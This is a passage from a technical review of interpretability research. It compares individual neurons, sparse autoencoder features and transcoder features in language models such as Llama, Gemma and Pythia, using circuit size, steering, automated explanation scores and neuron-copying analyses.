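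Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of baseline, since earlier work had treated coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. Suppose a single hidden neuron carried the whole distinction between singular and plural. A circuit built from hidden activations would need only that neuron. But the neuron affects the output by adding a multiple of its value vector, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, probably few of them exactly zero. A circuit built from output coordinates would therefore need a large share of the 4,096 to preserve that neuron's effect.

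The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for hidden activations had more extreme values, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. High-scoring neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, hidden activations again gave circuits about a hundred times smaller than output coordinates did, and came close to SAEs.

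This is strong evidence that the old baseline was unfair to neurons, but it doesn't settle how neurons compare with transcoders. The SAEs in these tests reconstruct layer outputs, and Arora and colleagues did not test a transcoder on the task. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with thresholded neurons, but Arora and colleagues object that this still leaves out the obvious comparison, which is to run the same tracing method on neurons instead of features.

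Connections between neurons are also less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. A list of 200 neurons is manageable, but a diagram with 100,000 connections is too large to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

To test whether circuits of neurons are also informative, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder.

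For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues read these using automatically generated descriptions. For each neuron, a language model writes 20 candidate descriptions, a second model predicts the neuron's activations from each, and the system keeps the one that gives the best predictions. Arora and colleagues then sorted 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions into six clusters: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin". These match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a different method.

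Next, they steered the model by multiplying a cluster's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the clusters' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named another state's capital. Steering the sixth cluster, the one for states, did not change the top answer.

A single neuron could have almost as much effect. One neuron in layer 23 is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling this neuron alone to between zero and twice its normal activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

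The steering results are good evidence that the model uses these neurons in roughly the way their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about how readable the whole circuit is, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and left the other 234 out of the diagram. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons that appeared at many token positions in the circuits for every dataset, because these seemed to carry no task-specific information. In another case study, where the model guesses a user's gender, six of those 12 had average attributions between 6% and 14%, larger than those of most neurons with a description. Neurons, like transcoder features, include a few dense units that affect the output and are hard to explain.

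### Small circuits of neurons with several meanings

A circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic. For example, a neuron might fire on plural nouns and also on Korean text. Because the benchmark sentences contain no Korean, the neuron would reliably detect plurals in this test and be useful in the circuit. On ordinary text, its activation would be as ambiguous as that of any other polysemantic neuron.

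Fixing the neurons outside the circuit at their average values also makes the circuit's task easier. If the averages come from sentences like those in the test, the fixed neurons still supply what the sentences have in common, such as being in English and needing a verb next. The 200 neurons in the circuit only have to carry what differs between the sentences, which is mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. When Arora and colleagues set the outside neurons to zero instead, hidden activations still gave the smallest circuits.

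Some neurons in the agreement circuit have several meanings. In sentences like the one about the secretaries, the highest-scoring neuron at the position just before the verb has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of pairs of names such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages, such as the German "werden". Treating positive and negative activations as separate units removes part of the ambiguity. Other neurons are more consistent, such as one in layer 17 that has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages.

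A description can also miss what a neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues had the model add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and for each possible last digit they found neurons whose attribution separated sums with that digit from the rest. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored higher on such a sum than on another sum 99.9% of the time, but its automatic description mentions only the word "and" before lists. They found this neuron by searching for the last digit, so they had to know in advance what to look for, as with a probe.

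Transcoder features can also have misleading labels, as the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 showed. But the problem is worse for neurons, because even a correct description of what a neuron usually does may not explain why it is active on a particular input. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better descriptions and ways to sort neurons into clusters.

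### Groups of neurons

An intermediate view is that the right unit is a small group of neurons that fire together. On this view, a concept can involve several neurons, like the three that together identify "social security", and each neuron can belong to several groups. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) looks for such groups without deciding in advance which concepts they should represent.

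They record an MLP layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes one group by giving every neuron a positive or negative weight. Each entry of Y measures how strongly a group is present on a token. These entries can't be negative, so a group can add its pattern to a token's activations but not subtract it. The method alternates between improving Z and improving Y. At each step it keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each column of Z, which in Llama 3.1 8B leaves about 143 neurons per group. A group with weights z writes W_out z to the residual stream, which is the same weighted sum of value vectors that the layer uses.

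For their main tests, Shafran and colleagues found 100 groups per layer from 200 sentences about 20 concepts. GPT-4o-mini described each group from the tokens where it was most present, then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than three quarters of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the others, about the same as for public SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

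The groups did better at steering. Shafran and colleagues amplified one group at a time while the model continued the prompt "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The groups outperformed SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that steers with the difference between average activations on sentences with and without a chosen concept.

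However, the comparison with public SAEs is not quite even, because the groups came from a small set of sentences written to express clear concepts, while the SAE features were a random sample from much larger collections. Shafran and colleagues also trained SAEs with 100 features on the same 200 sentences, and these did worse than the groups. But they report that such small SAEs were difficult to train, so this result doesn't show how the two methods would compare at full size.

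Shafran and colleagues' clearest result concerns days of the week. The groups for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each group also includes neurons specific to its day. They amplified the shared and day-specific neurons separately in GPT-2 Large and measured how the logits for each day's name changed. The table shows three of the seven days.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Sunday |
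|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all seven days | +5.8 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Only in Monday's group | +2.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Only in Thursday's group | −0.9 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Only in Sunday's group | −0.4 | −2.0 | +2.6 |

The shared neurons promote every day of the week, and each of the others mostly promotes its own day and suppresses the rest. A researcher who studied one shared neuron and treated each day as a separate concept would call it polysemantic, but it has a consistent role as part of "day of the week". Some neurons with several meanings may therefore be components of related concepts.

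Shafran and colleagues suggest that the same structure explains why a feature in a small SAE often splits into several in a larger one. The larger SAE may be separating combinations that the model builds from shared neurons. To test for such a hierarchy more widely, they then applied the factorisation to the groups themselves, merging them into broader groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, a broader group promoted 46% of the tokens promoted by the narrower groups within it, compared with 5% for groups paired at random.

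Groups of neurons lose some of the advantages of single neurons. The neurons in a group are parts of the model, but a researcher has to learn the groups from data, and because ZY only approximates A, there is again an unexplained error. Shafran and colleagues have tested at most 500 groups at a time, on fewer than a thousand sentences. They leave open whether the method works with the thousands of groups it would need to cover as many concepts as a transcoder with tens of thousands of features.

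## Whether learned features are easier to explain than neurons in tests

Researchers have found convincing labels for some neurons and some features, so individual examples can't show which are easier to explain. A fairer comparison is to sample both at random and test how well people or language models can say what makes each neuron or feature fire. Results range from a large advantage for features to almost none, and much of this variation comes from which activations a test includes.

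### How the tests work

In a blind rating, a person reads text examples that activate a unit and judges whether they have a clear pattern, without knowing whether the unit is a neuron or a feature. This is slow, so such studies cover at most a few hundred units.

Automated tests use language models instead. One model reads examples of a unit's activations and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and does one of three tasks:

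- **Simulation:** it predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token of new text. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection:** it reads whole passages and decides for each one whether the unit fires anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** it reads passages with a token highlighted and decides whether the unit fires on that token.

In a sorting test, the judge sees some examples of a unit's activations and then, without needing a description of the unit, has to tell further examples of its activations from those of other units.

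A good detection or fuzzing score shows that someone can describe the unit, but not that the unit has only one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to five unrelated concepts, and the test has 50 passages where it fires and 50 where it doesn't. A description that names one concept gets about 10 of the active passages and all of the inactive ones right, for a score of about 60%. A description that lists all five could score 100% even though the neuron is polysemantic.

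Most tests use randomly chosen inactive passages, which rarely resemble the active ones, so a description that is too broad can still score well. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a transcoder feature that had perfect detection and fuzzing scores when described as the verb "search" and its variants. The feature fired on some of these words but not on other instances of "search" in the same passages. A test with inactive passages about searching might have shown that the description was too broad.

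### Why the strongest activations flatter a neuron

A hypothetical neuron fires on 10,000 tokens of a text sample, with activations between 0 and 10. Of these tokens, 100 are in Korean text, with activations spread evenly between 6 and 10. The other 9,900 involve other concepts, and their activations are all below 6. Someone looks at the strongest examples and describes the neuron as "Korean text". The table shows how this description would do in a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, depending on how the researcher picks the active ones.

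| How the 50 active passages are chosen | Korean passages among them | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 strongest activations | 50 | 100% |
| Five from each of ten equal intervals of strength | 20 | 70% |
| Five from each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength | 0.5 on average | 50.5% |

The same neuron and description can score anywhere from perfect to barely above chance, depending on how the test activations are sampled. Sampling by intervals gives strong activations extra weight because they are rare, while sampling by rank (quantiles) weights all activations equally. Both methods are reasonable, because strong activations change the model's output more, but researchers usually encounter weak ones.

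Transcoder features can have the same problem. Quirke and colleagues show one from the small language model SmolLM2-135M that fires in Python documentation strings across the top 70% of its activations. In the bottom 30%, it also fires in a wide range of text that isn't code. So the question is whether features stay consistent further down their activation range than neurons do.

### Early comparisons in a one-block model

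Bricken and colleagues compared the 512 neurons of their one-block transformer with eight times as many features from a sparse autoencoder. For a blind rating, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, and one of the study's authors scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The rater gave points for confidence in an explanation, for how specific it was, and for how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the unit promotes. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

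Bricken and colleagues also ran a simulation test, adapted from one that Bills and colleagues had developed for GPT-2's neurons. The original test mixed the text that activated a unit most strongly with random text. A sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so predicting its activations is mostly the easy task of telling large values from zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew half of their examples from across the activation range. Anthropic's model Claude still predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

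In a further test, on outputs, Claude read a unit's description and guessed whether a given token was among those the unit most promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. This result is useful because it doesn't depend directly on how activations are sampled for the test.

Features did clearly better than neurons in all of these tests, but the conditions put neurons at a disadvantage. The layer had only 512 neurons to represent a great many concepts, and Bricken and colleagues did not try discarding the neurons' weaker activations. They also left out the features that never fired and 292 very rare features with unusual properties, about 7% of the total. The tests used SAE features, so the results are not direct evidence about transcoders.

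### Transcoders against thresholded neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders in an 18-layer model. To give the neurons a better chance, they set every neuron activation below a cutoff to zero and tried a range of cutoffs. They evaluated each method on two automated measures of interpretability, on sparsity, and on how accurately it reproduced the MLP layers' outputs.

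Raising the cutoff made neurons easier to interpret, and at a high enough cutoff they scored about as well as the smallest transcoders. But raising it also removed more of the layer's output. Over the whole range of cutoffs, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on every metric, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones. The largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 features active per token. Its features were easier to interpret than those of smaller ones, but it had also trained for longer.

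Their cutoff may have put neurons at some disadvantage. A single cutoff for all layers keeps many neurons in layers with large activations and few in layers with small ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that activation sizes differ a lot between layers in some models, so they selected neurons separately in each layer. If the 18-layer model has gated MLP layers, a positive cutoff also removes every negative activation, however large.

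Arora and colleagues object more generally to how such comparisons treat neurons. Their attribution method, described earlier, sets no activations to zero, so the poor accuracy of thresholded neurons no longer counts against using neurons. This is a good reply on accuracy, but it doesn't make any single neuron easier to describe. A neuron may matter for a task because of a weak activation, and descriptions are least reliable for weak activations.

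### Neurons on a benchmark built for SAEs

The strongest evidence for neurons comes from Ye and colleagues, who tested them on *SAEBench*, a standard benchmark. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built it from eight kinds of test because they thought researchers relied too much on sparsity and reconstruction error. Ye and colleagues ran these tests on SAEs, transcoders and neurons in five models. They tested neurons with all activations kept, and again with only the 10 largest on each token. They also included a model with random weights for comparison. The table gives the main results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

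| Test | Transcoder | SAE | All neurons | 10 strongest neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Sparse probing | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removing a false correlation | 0.104 | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

The explanation score is a version of detection. In Karvonen and colleagues' account, the judge sees 14 passages for each unit: the two that activate it most, two sampled with a preference for strong activations, and ten chosen at random. The score therefore barely tests weak activations. A score of 0.7 is also much less impressive than it sounds, because a judge could do at least as well by always answering "no". That strategy would be right about 71% of the time if none of the random passages activated the unit. Ye and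 colleagues describe the test as having exactly two active passages, in which case the same strategy would score 86%, higher than any average in the table.

Comparing the scores with the random model's is more informative. Transcoder features score 0.111 above it. Neurons thresholded to the 10 strongest score 0.093 above it, more than four fifths of the transcoder's improvement, and unthresholded neurons score 0.031 above it, about a quarter. The pattern in Llama 3.1 8B is similar, with 0.817 for an SAE, 0.807 for thresholded neurons, 0.751 for unthresholded neurons and 0.656 for random weights. But thresholding might also raise a random model's score, and Ye and colleagues don't report that comparison.

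They emphasise that the differences between methods are usually smaller than the variation between seeds and layers, but they also found that SAEs had a slight, consistent advantage in explanation scores. A near tie on this test is weak evidence that two kinds of unit are equally good. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated explanation scores often fail to distinguish between SAE designs.

The sparse probes, which are like those of Gurnee and colleagues, test for known concepts such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Neurons score almost as well as features here, but so does the random model, whose neurons have learned nothing, so some of these tasks must be easy to solve from the words alone. Keeping only the 10 strongest neurons lowered the score to 0.768, below the random model's 0.798. When Ye and colleagues kept more neurons, probing scores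 rose but explanation scores fell, so no single setting made neurons both easiest to describe and most informative about these concepts.

A unit can also get a high probing score without standing for the concept. As in the agreement circuit, a neuron with several meanings can score well if its other meanings don't appear in the test. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that probes could detect two-word phrases almost perfectly from neurons whose strongest activations were nearly always on something else.

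Absorption is the fault described earlier in which a general feature, such as one for dogs, fails to fire where a more specific one fires. Ye and colleagues count the absence of absorption as an advantage of neurons, and no sparsity penalty pushes neurons towards this fault. But the random model also does better than the transcoder on this test, so a low absorption score is not evidence that a unit represents anything clearly.

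Features had their largest advantage over neurons in removing a false correlation. In this test, a classifier learns to identify professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so it partly relies on gender. Researchers then switch off the 20 units most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy the classifier regains. The SAE recovered 17% and the transcoder 10%, compared with about 4% for neurons. In Llama, the SAE recovered 22% and neurons 5%. Ye and colleagues warn that this score can move from below 10% to above 40% when the number of units switched off changes.

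Another test in the benchmark measures whether a method can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. No method changed the intended fact in more than 1.2% of cases. All of them left the other facts unchanged at least 94% of the time, but an edit that does almost nothing would do the same, so this result doesn't favour either side.

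### The human study

Ye and colleagues also had one author rate 50 random units from each source in the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, without knowing each unit's source. For each unit, the rater saw the ten texts that activated it most strongly in a sample of 200 million tokens. A unit counted as superficial if it responded to something like a particular word or punctuation mark, and as conceptual if it responded to a topic, a sentiment or another idea that spans several tokens.

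| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Thresholded neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the methods are of comparable quality because they yield similar numbers of conceptual units. That is reasonable if the aim is to find interesting concepts, but a unit that responds only to the word "the" also has a single, clear meaning, even if it isn't a very useful one. Including such units, the rater could interpret 27 of the 50 transcoder features, compared with 18 thresholded neurons and 14 unthresholded ones. The gap between 27 and 18 could be chance in samples this small, but it hardly supports the claim that transcoders offer no advantage. The test also favoured neurons, because the rater saw only the strongest activations.

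In a second task, the rater tried to guess which of four sources a unit came from. They recognised unthresholded neurons 86% of the time, mainly because the activations were small and varied a lot. Accuracy for the other three sources was between 13% and 28%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Thresholded neurons evidently look much like features in a list of top examples, although the similarity may not hold at lower activations.

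The comparison was uneven in two other ways. Ye and colleagues used a transcoder with 16,384 features for a layer with 9,216 neurons, less than twice as many units. If transcoders have an advantage because they have enough units to separate concepts that share neurons, one this narrow can show only part of it. The features were also active more often than the neurons. The transcoder had an L0 of 89, so its average feature was active on 0.54% of tokens. This was about five times the rate for the average neuron, which was active on 0.11% of tokens because only 10 neurons were kept per token.

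### Transcoders against SAEs

Two other studies often come up in this debate, but their interpretability tests compare transcoders only with SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M. They worked blind and looked only at the text that activated each feature most.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
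| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three in 50 means little, and Dunefsky and colleagues claim only that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. A more striking difference is that 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features. Ye and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma, where the transcoder had more superficial features than the SAE. Their rater found no clear pattern in 23 of 50 transcoder features, compared with only one in Dunefsky and colleagues' study, so the rater was either much stricter or had harder features to interpret. Percentages from different human studies are therefore not comparable.

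In automated tests, Paulo and colleagues found a much larger advantage for transcoders. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from 40 examples, four from each tenth of the activation range. It then judged 50 passages that activated the feature, sampled the same way, and 50 that did not. The table shows their results for SAEs and for skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. All had 32 active features per token.

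| Model | Number of features | Fuzzing: SAE / transcoder | Detection: SAE / transcoder | Simulation: SAE / transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 74.6% / 86.4% | 70.2% / 80.9% | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 78.4% / 89.5% | 72.7% / 83.8% | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2% / 85.7% | 71.7% / 79.4% | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5% / 84.6% | 75.8% / 79.6% | 0.35 / 0.44 |

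A plain transcoder for Pythia-160M scored 85.4% on fuzzing, almost as high as the skip transcoder, so the linear path isn't the main reason for the difference. Descriptions of transcoder features also stayed accurate at lower activations than descriptions of SAE features did, which suggests that transcoder features keep the same meaning over more of their activation range.

The disagreement with Dunefsky and colleagues may arise because the two groups trained their SAEs on different vectors. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on the layer's input, which is also a transcoder's input, whereas Paulo and colleagues trained theirs to reconstruct the layer's output. Part of the larger gap that Paulo and colleagues found may therefore come from giving the SAEs and transcoders different inputs. The differences may also be mostly among weaker activations, which Dunefsky and colleagues didn't examine.

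These results can be combined with evidence that SAE features are easier to explain than neurons only if the models, widths and tests are the same. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers in which SAE features scored much higher than neurons, even when only the most active neurons in the layer counted. If transcoders also beat SAEs, that would imply that they beat thresholded neurons by even more, but Ye and colleagues found all three close together.

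### How often a unit fires

Most studies report the average score over a random sample of units, which gives a feature that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires on every second token. A researcher looking at the features active on a token will see the more common feature far more often.

For example, suppose a transcoder has 990 features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and 10 features that are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.5. The plain average is 0.90. But on a typical token, about six features are active, and five of them are from the low-scoring group, so weighting each feature by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.57.

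Quirke and colleagues found a case in which weighting scores by firing frequency reversed the result. To eliminate weak activations, they trained binary transcoders, whose features are either fully on or off. In SmolLM2-135M, the unweighted average fuzzing score of these features matched or exceeded that of ordinary transcoder features in every layer they tested. When they weighted the scores, the binary features often did worse.

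The reason was a group of very dense features. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, with no pattern anyone could identify, while no ordinary feature fired on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information usually contained in weak activations had moved into these dense features. If so, their method concentrated the ambiguity in a few units instead of removing it, so it barely affects a plain average.

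The reversal did not appear in a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where they trained each type once. Binary features had higher fuzzing scores both without weighting (0.88 against 0.78) and with it (0.80 against 0.66). Weighting lowered the scores of both types, so the features that fire most often were harder to explain in this model too.

Units that fire rarely are also easier to test, whether or not they have a single meaning. A unit that fires independently on 1% of tokens is active somewhere in 72% of passages of 128 tokens, the length used in SAEBench, while one that fires on 0.1% is active in only 12%. For the more frequent unit, random passages are a poor source of inactive examples, and a judge has to decide whether a brief trigger occurs anywhere in a long text. This may have helped the thresholded neurons in Ye and colleagues' comparison, which fired much less often than the transcoder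 features.

### Why the studies disagree

The range of activations tested probably explains a good part of the disagreement, because changing it within a single study changes the result. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting test, for example, neurons matched transcoder features only on their strongest activations. Ye and colleagues found a near tie using tests that favour strong activations, while Bricken and colleagues found a large gap using tests that include weak ones.

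Two studies compared transcoders with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Ye and colleagues found a difference of less than one percentage point in explanation scores, while Paulo and colleagues found a difference of about four points in both detection and fuzzing. But Paulo and colleagues used a transcoder that was eight times as wide and had about a third as many active features per token, and they sampled the full activation range. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, comparing them can't show how much each one affected the results.

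The layer tested also matters. The main results of Ye and colleagues come from middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found most of the neurons in Pythia that seemed to have one meaning. Neurons that share many word combinations were more common in early layers, so features might have a larger advantage in tests there. The model of Bricken and colleagues had only one MLP layer, which had to do the work of both early and late layers.

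The last difference is how much of the layer's output the neurons have to account for. Ye and colleagues' 10 strongest neurons were nearly as easy to explain as transcoder features, but accounted for only a quarter as much of the variance in the output. Keeping more neurons would narrow that gap, but their explanation scores would fall towards the full layer's 0.710. Ameisen and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the cutoff, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neurons can be about as easy to explain as features when a researcher reads only the few strongest, but features have the advantage when the units also have to reproduce most of the layer's output.

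## How many transcoder features are copies of neurons

Neurons and transcoder features overlap, although the tests above treat them as separate sets. Training often gives a feature nearly the same weights as one of the layer's neurons, so a researcher who interprets such a feature is largely interpreting the neuron.

### An early sign in a small model

Chalnev noticed this in *Sparse MLP Distillation*, a post about training a wider, sparser MLP layer to imitate an existing one. The new layer was effectively a transcoder, with four times as many units as the original, which came from a two-block model trained on short stories. About 29% of the transcoder's features had a decoder vector that closely matched a single neuron's, or slightly more than one such feature per original neuron on average.

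These copies fired far more often than the other features and accounted for most of the reconstruction of the layer's output. They were also harder to interpret. Chalnev rated the first 50 features from 0 to 4, and the copies averaged 1.2, compared with 2.8 for the rest.

A stronger sparsity penalty seems to discourage copying. In a comment on the post, Noa Nabeshima described similar networks for a four-block model. Copies became rarer as the penalty rose and had almost disappeared at the highest setting. Replacing a single MLP layer with one of those networks still avoided 81% to 96% of the increase in loss caused by deleting that layer.

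### What counts as a neuron feature

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for copies in much larger models, whose MLP layers are gated. A gated neuron multiplies two projections of the input, while a transcoder feature uses only one, so it isn't obvious how to compare them. Their solution is to split each neuron by sign, as mentioned earlier. When the gate value g is large, the activation is close to g · u, and

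g · u = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²] / 4

If w_gate and w_up are the neuron's rows in W_gate and W_up, then g + u is the dot product of x with w_up + w_gate. When g and u are both 3, the whole activation of 9 comes from the first square, so the neuron is responding to the direction w_up + w_gate. When g is 3 and u is −3, the activation is −9 and comes entirely from the second square, so the neuron is responding to w_up − w_gate. Each half of the neuron therefore reads one direction and writes one direction (the value vector or its negative), like a transcoder feature.

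This works best when g and u are about equal in size. If g is 6 and u is 1, the activation is much more sensitive to u than to g, so the direction is closer to w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that, for strong activations, the average direction roughly matched the sum or the difference.

They then compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors are both similar enough to those of the same neuron, with a threshold of usually 0.6 or 0.7. Accidental matches are very unlikely. The vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 entries, and a random vector's best match among 20,480 random directions, one for each half of a neuron in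 a layer, would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. In most transcoders, neuron features also form a visibly separate cluster, although the threshold that best separates it varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

A matching decoder vector isn't enough to show that a feature is a copy of a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski took features whose decoder vectors closely matched a neuron's and measured how well the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired. They used AUC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it doesn't. The median AUC was about 0.98 when the encoder similarity was between 0.7 and 0.85, but about 0.61 when it was between 0.3 and 0.5, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

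### A small share of features, a large share of activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski counted neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows six of these transcoders, at a threshold of 0.7. "Share of features" counts every feature in the transcoder once, and "share of activations" counts a feature each time it fires.

| Transcoder for | Share of features, first half of layers | Share of features, second half | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
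|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.6% | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B (cross-layer) | 23.9% | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 7% of the features but account for 53% of the activations, so on average a neuron feature fires about 15 times as often as a feature that isn't a copy of a neuron. Across all 13 transcoders, neuron features' share of activations in the second half of the model ranges from 14% to 59%, and exceeds half in seven. This share depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.6, at the layer two thirds of the way through each model, neuron features account for more than half of the activations in all but three transcoders, and for 83% in Gemma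 3 27B.

Neuron features are less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero in the earliest layers to more than 50% around the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to copy. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that neurons shared between many phrases are concentrated in the first quarter of the layers.

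The copies also contribute to particular predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how models completed short pieces of text. In nearly every transcoder they tested, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the features involved in the last third of the layers. In the Gemma 3 models, this share stayed about the same or rose when they kept only the ten most influential features per token.

A wide transcoder copies almost every neuron in the layer. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had at least one feature with a matching decoder vector in a transcoder with 32,000 features, and 93% did in one with 256,000. Expanding the transcoder to a million features did not increase the share. In a public transcoder for the same layer, a matched neuron typically had two features, one for each sign.

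### Why Ye and colleagues found so few matches

Ye and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite result. They compared the decoder vector of each of the 16,384 features in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with the neurons' value vectors. The highest similarity was below 0.3 for 66% of the features and above 0.9 for only 3.2%.

Distinguishing features from activations resolves most of the conflict. Suppose a transcoder has 100 copies that are each active on 1% of tokens and 900 other features that are each active on 0.1%. An average token then activates 1.0 copies and 0.9 other features, so copies account for 53% of the activations even though 90% of the features match no neuron. Ye and colleagues counted each feature once, which is the right way to measure what share of the transcoder's features are new. But that count greatly understates how often a researcher will see copies when reading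 the features active on a token.

Several details of the comparison also lowered the number of matches. The 0.9 cutoff leaves 31% of the features in between, and some of these would pass at 0.7. Ye and colleagues' formula uses the sign of the similarity, so a feature that copies the negative half of a neuron has a similarity near −1 and doesn't count as a match. They also studied a middle layer, where copies may be less common than in later layers.

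Their transcoder was also narrow, with fewer than two features per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using fewer than four features per neuron, because a small network can imitate a layer without copying its neurons. They trained gated networks of different widths to reproduce an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. A network as wide as the original copied 73% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.7. A network an eighth as wide copied fewer than 1%, yet it still explained 85% of the variance in the output.

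Readability doesn't distinguish copies from other features either. A rater in Ye and colleagues' study found a clear pattern in 23 of 50 matched pairs and in 20 of 43 features without a matching neuron. But the rater found a clear pattern in only 9 of 50 neurons without a matching feature, so the transcoder may have copied the more readable neurons.

### Do the other features match the layer's computation?

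A feature that isn't a copy of a neuron could still correspond to something real, such as a concept that several neurons detect together. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing how the layer and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input.

The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that shows how much each entry of the output changes per unit of change in each entry of the input. For a transcoder, it is a sum with one term for each active feature:

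J = Σ d_i e_iᵀ

Here the matrix d_i e_iᵀ turns a change along the encoder vector e_i into a change along the decoder vector d_i. Because J is a sum, one can compute it separately for neuron features and other features, then compare each part with the MLP layer's own Jacobian. The comparison again uses cosine similarity, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all its other features together. In late layers of the six Gemma 3 transcoders tested, the other features usually stayed around 0.1. A similarity of 0.3 is not as low as it seems, since a few dozen terms can't fully match a sum over thousands of neurons. But in late layers, the same number of the layer's strongest neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

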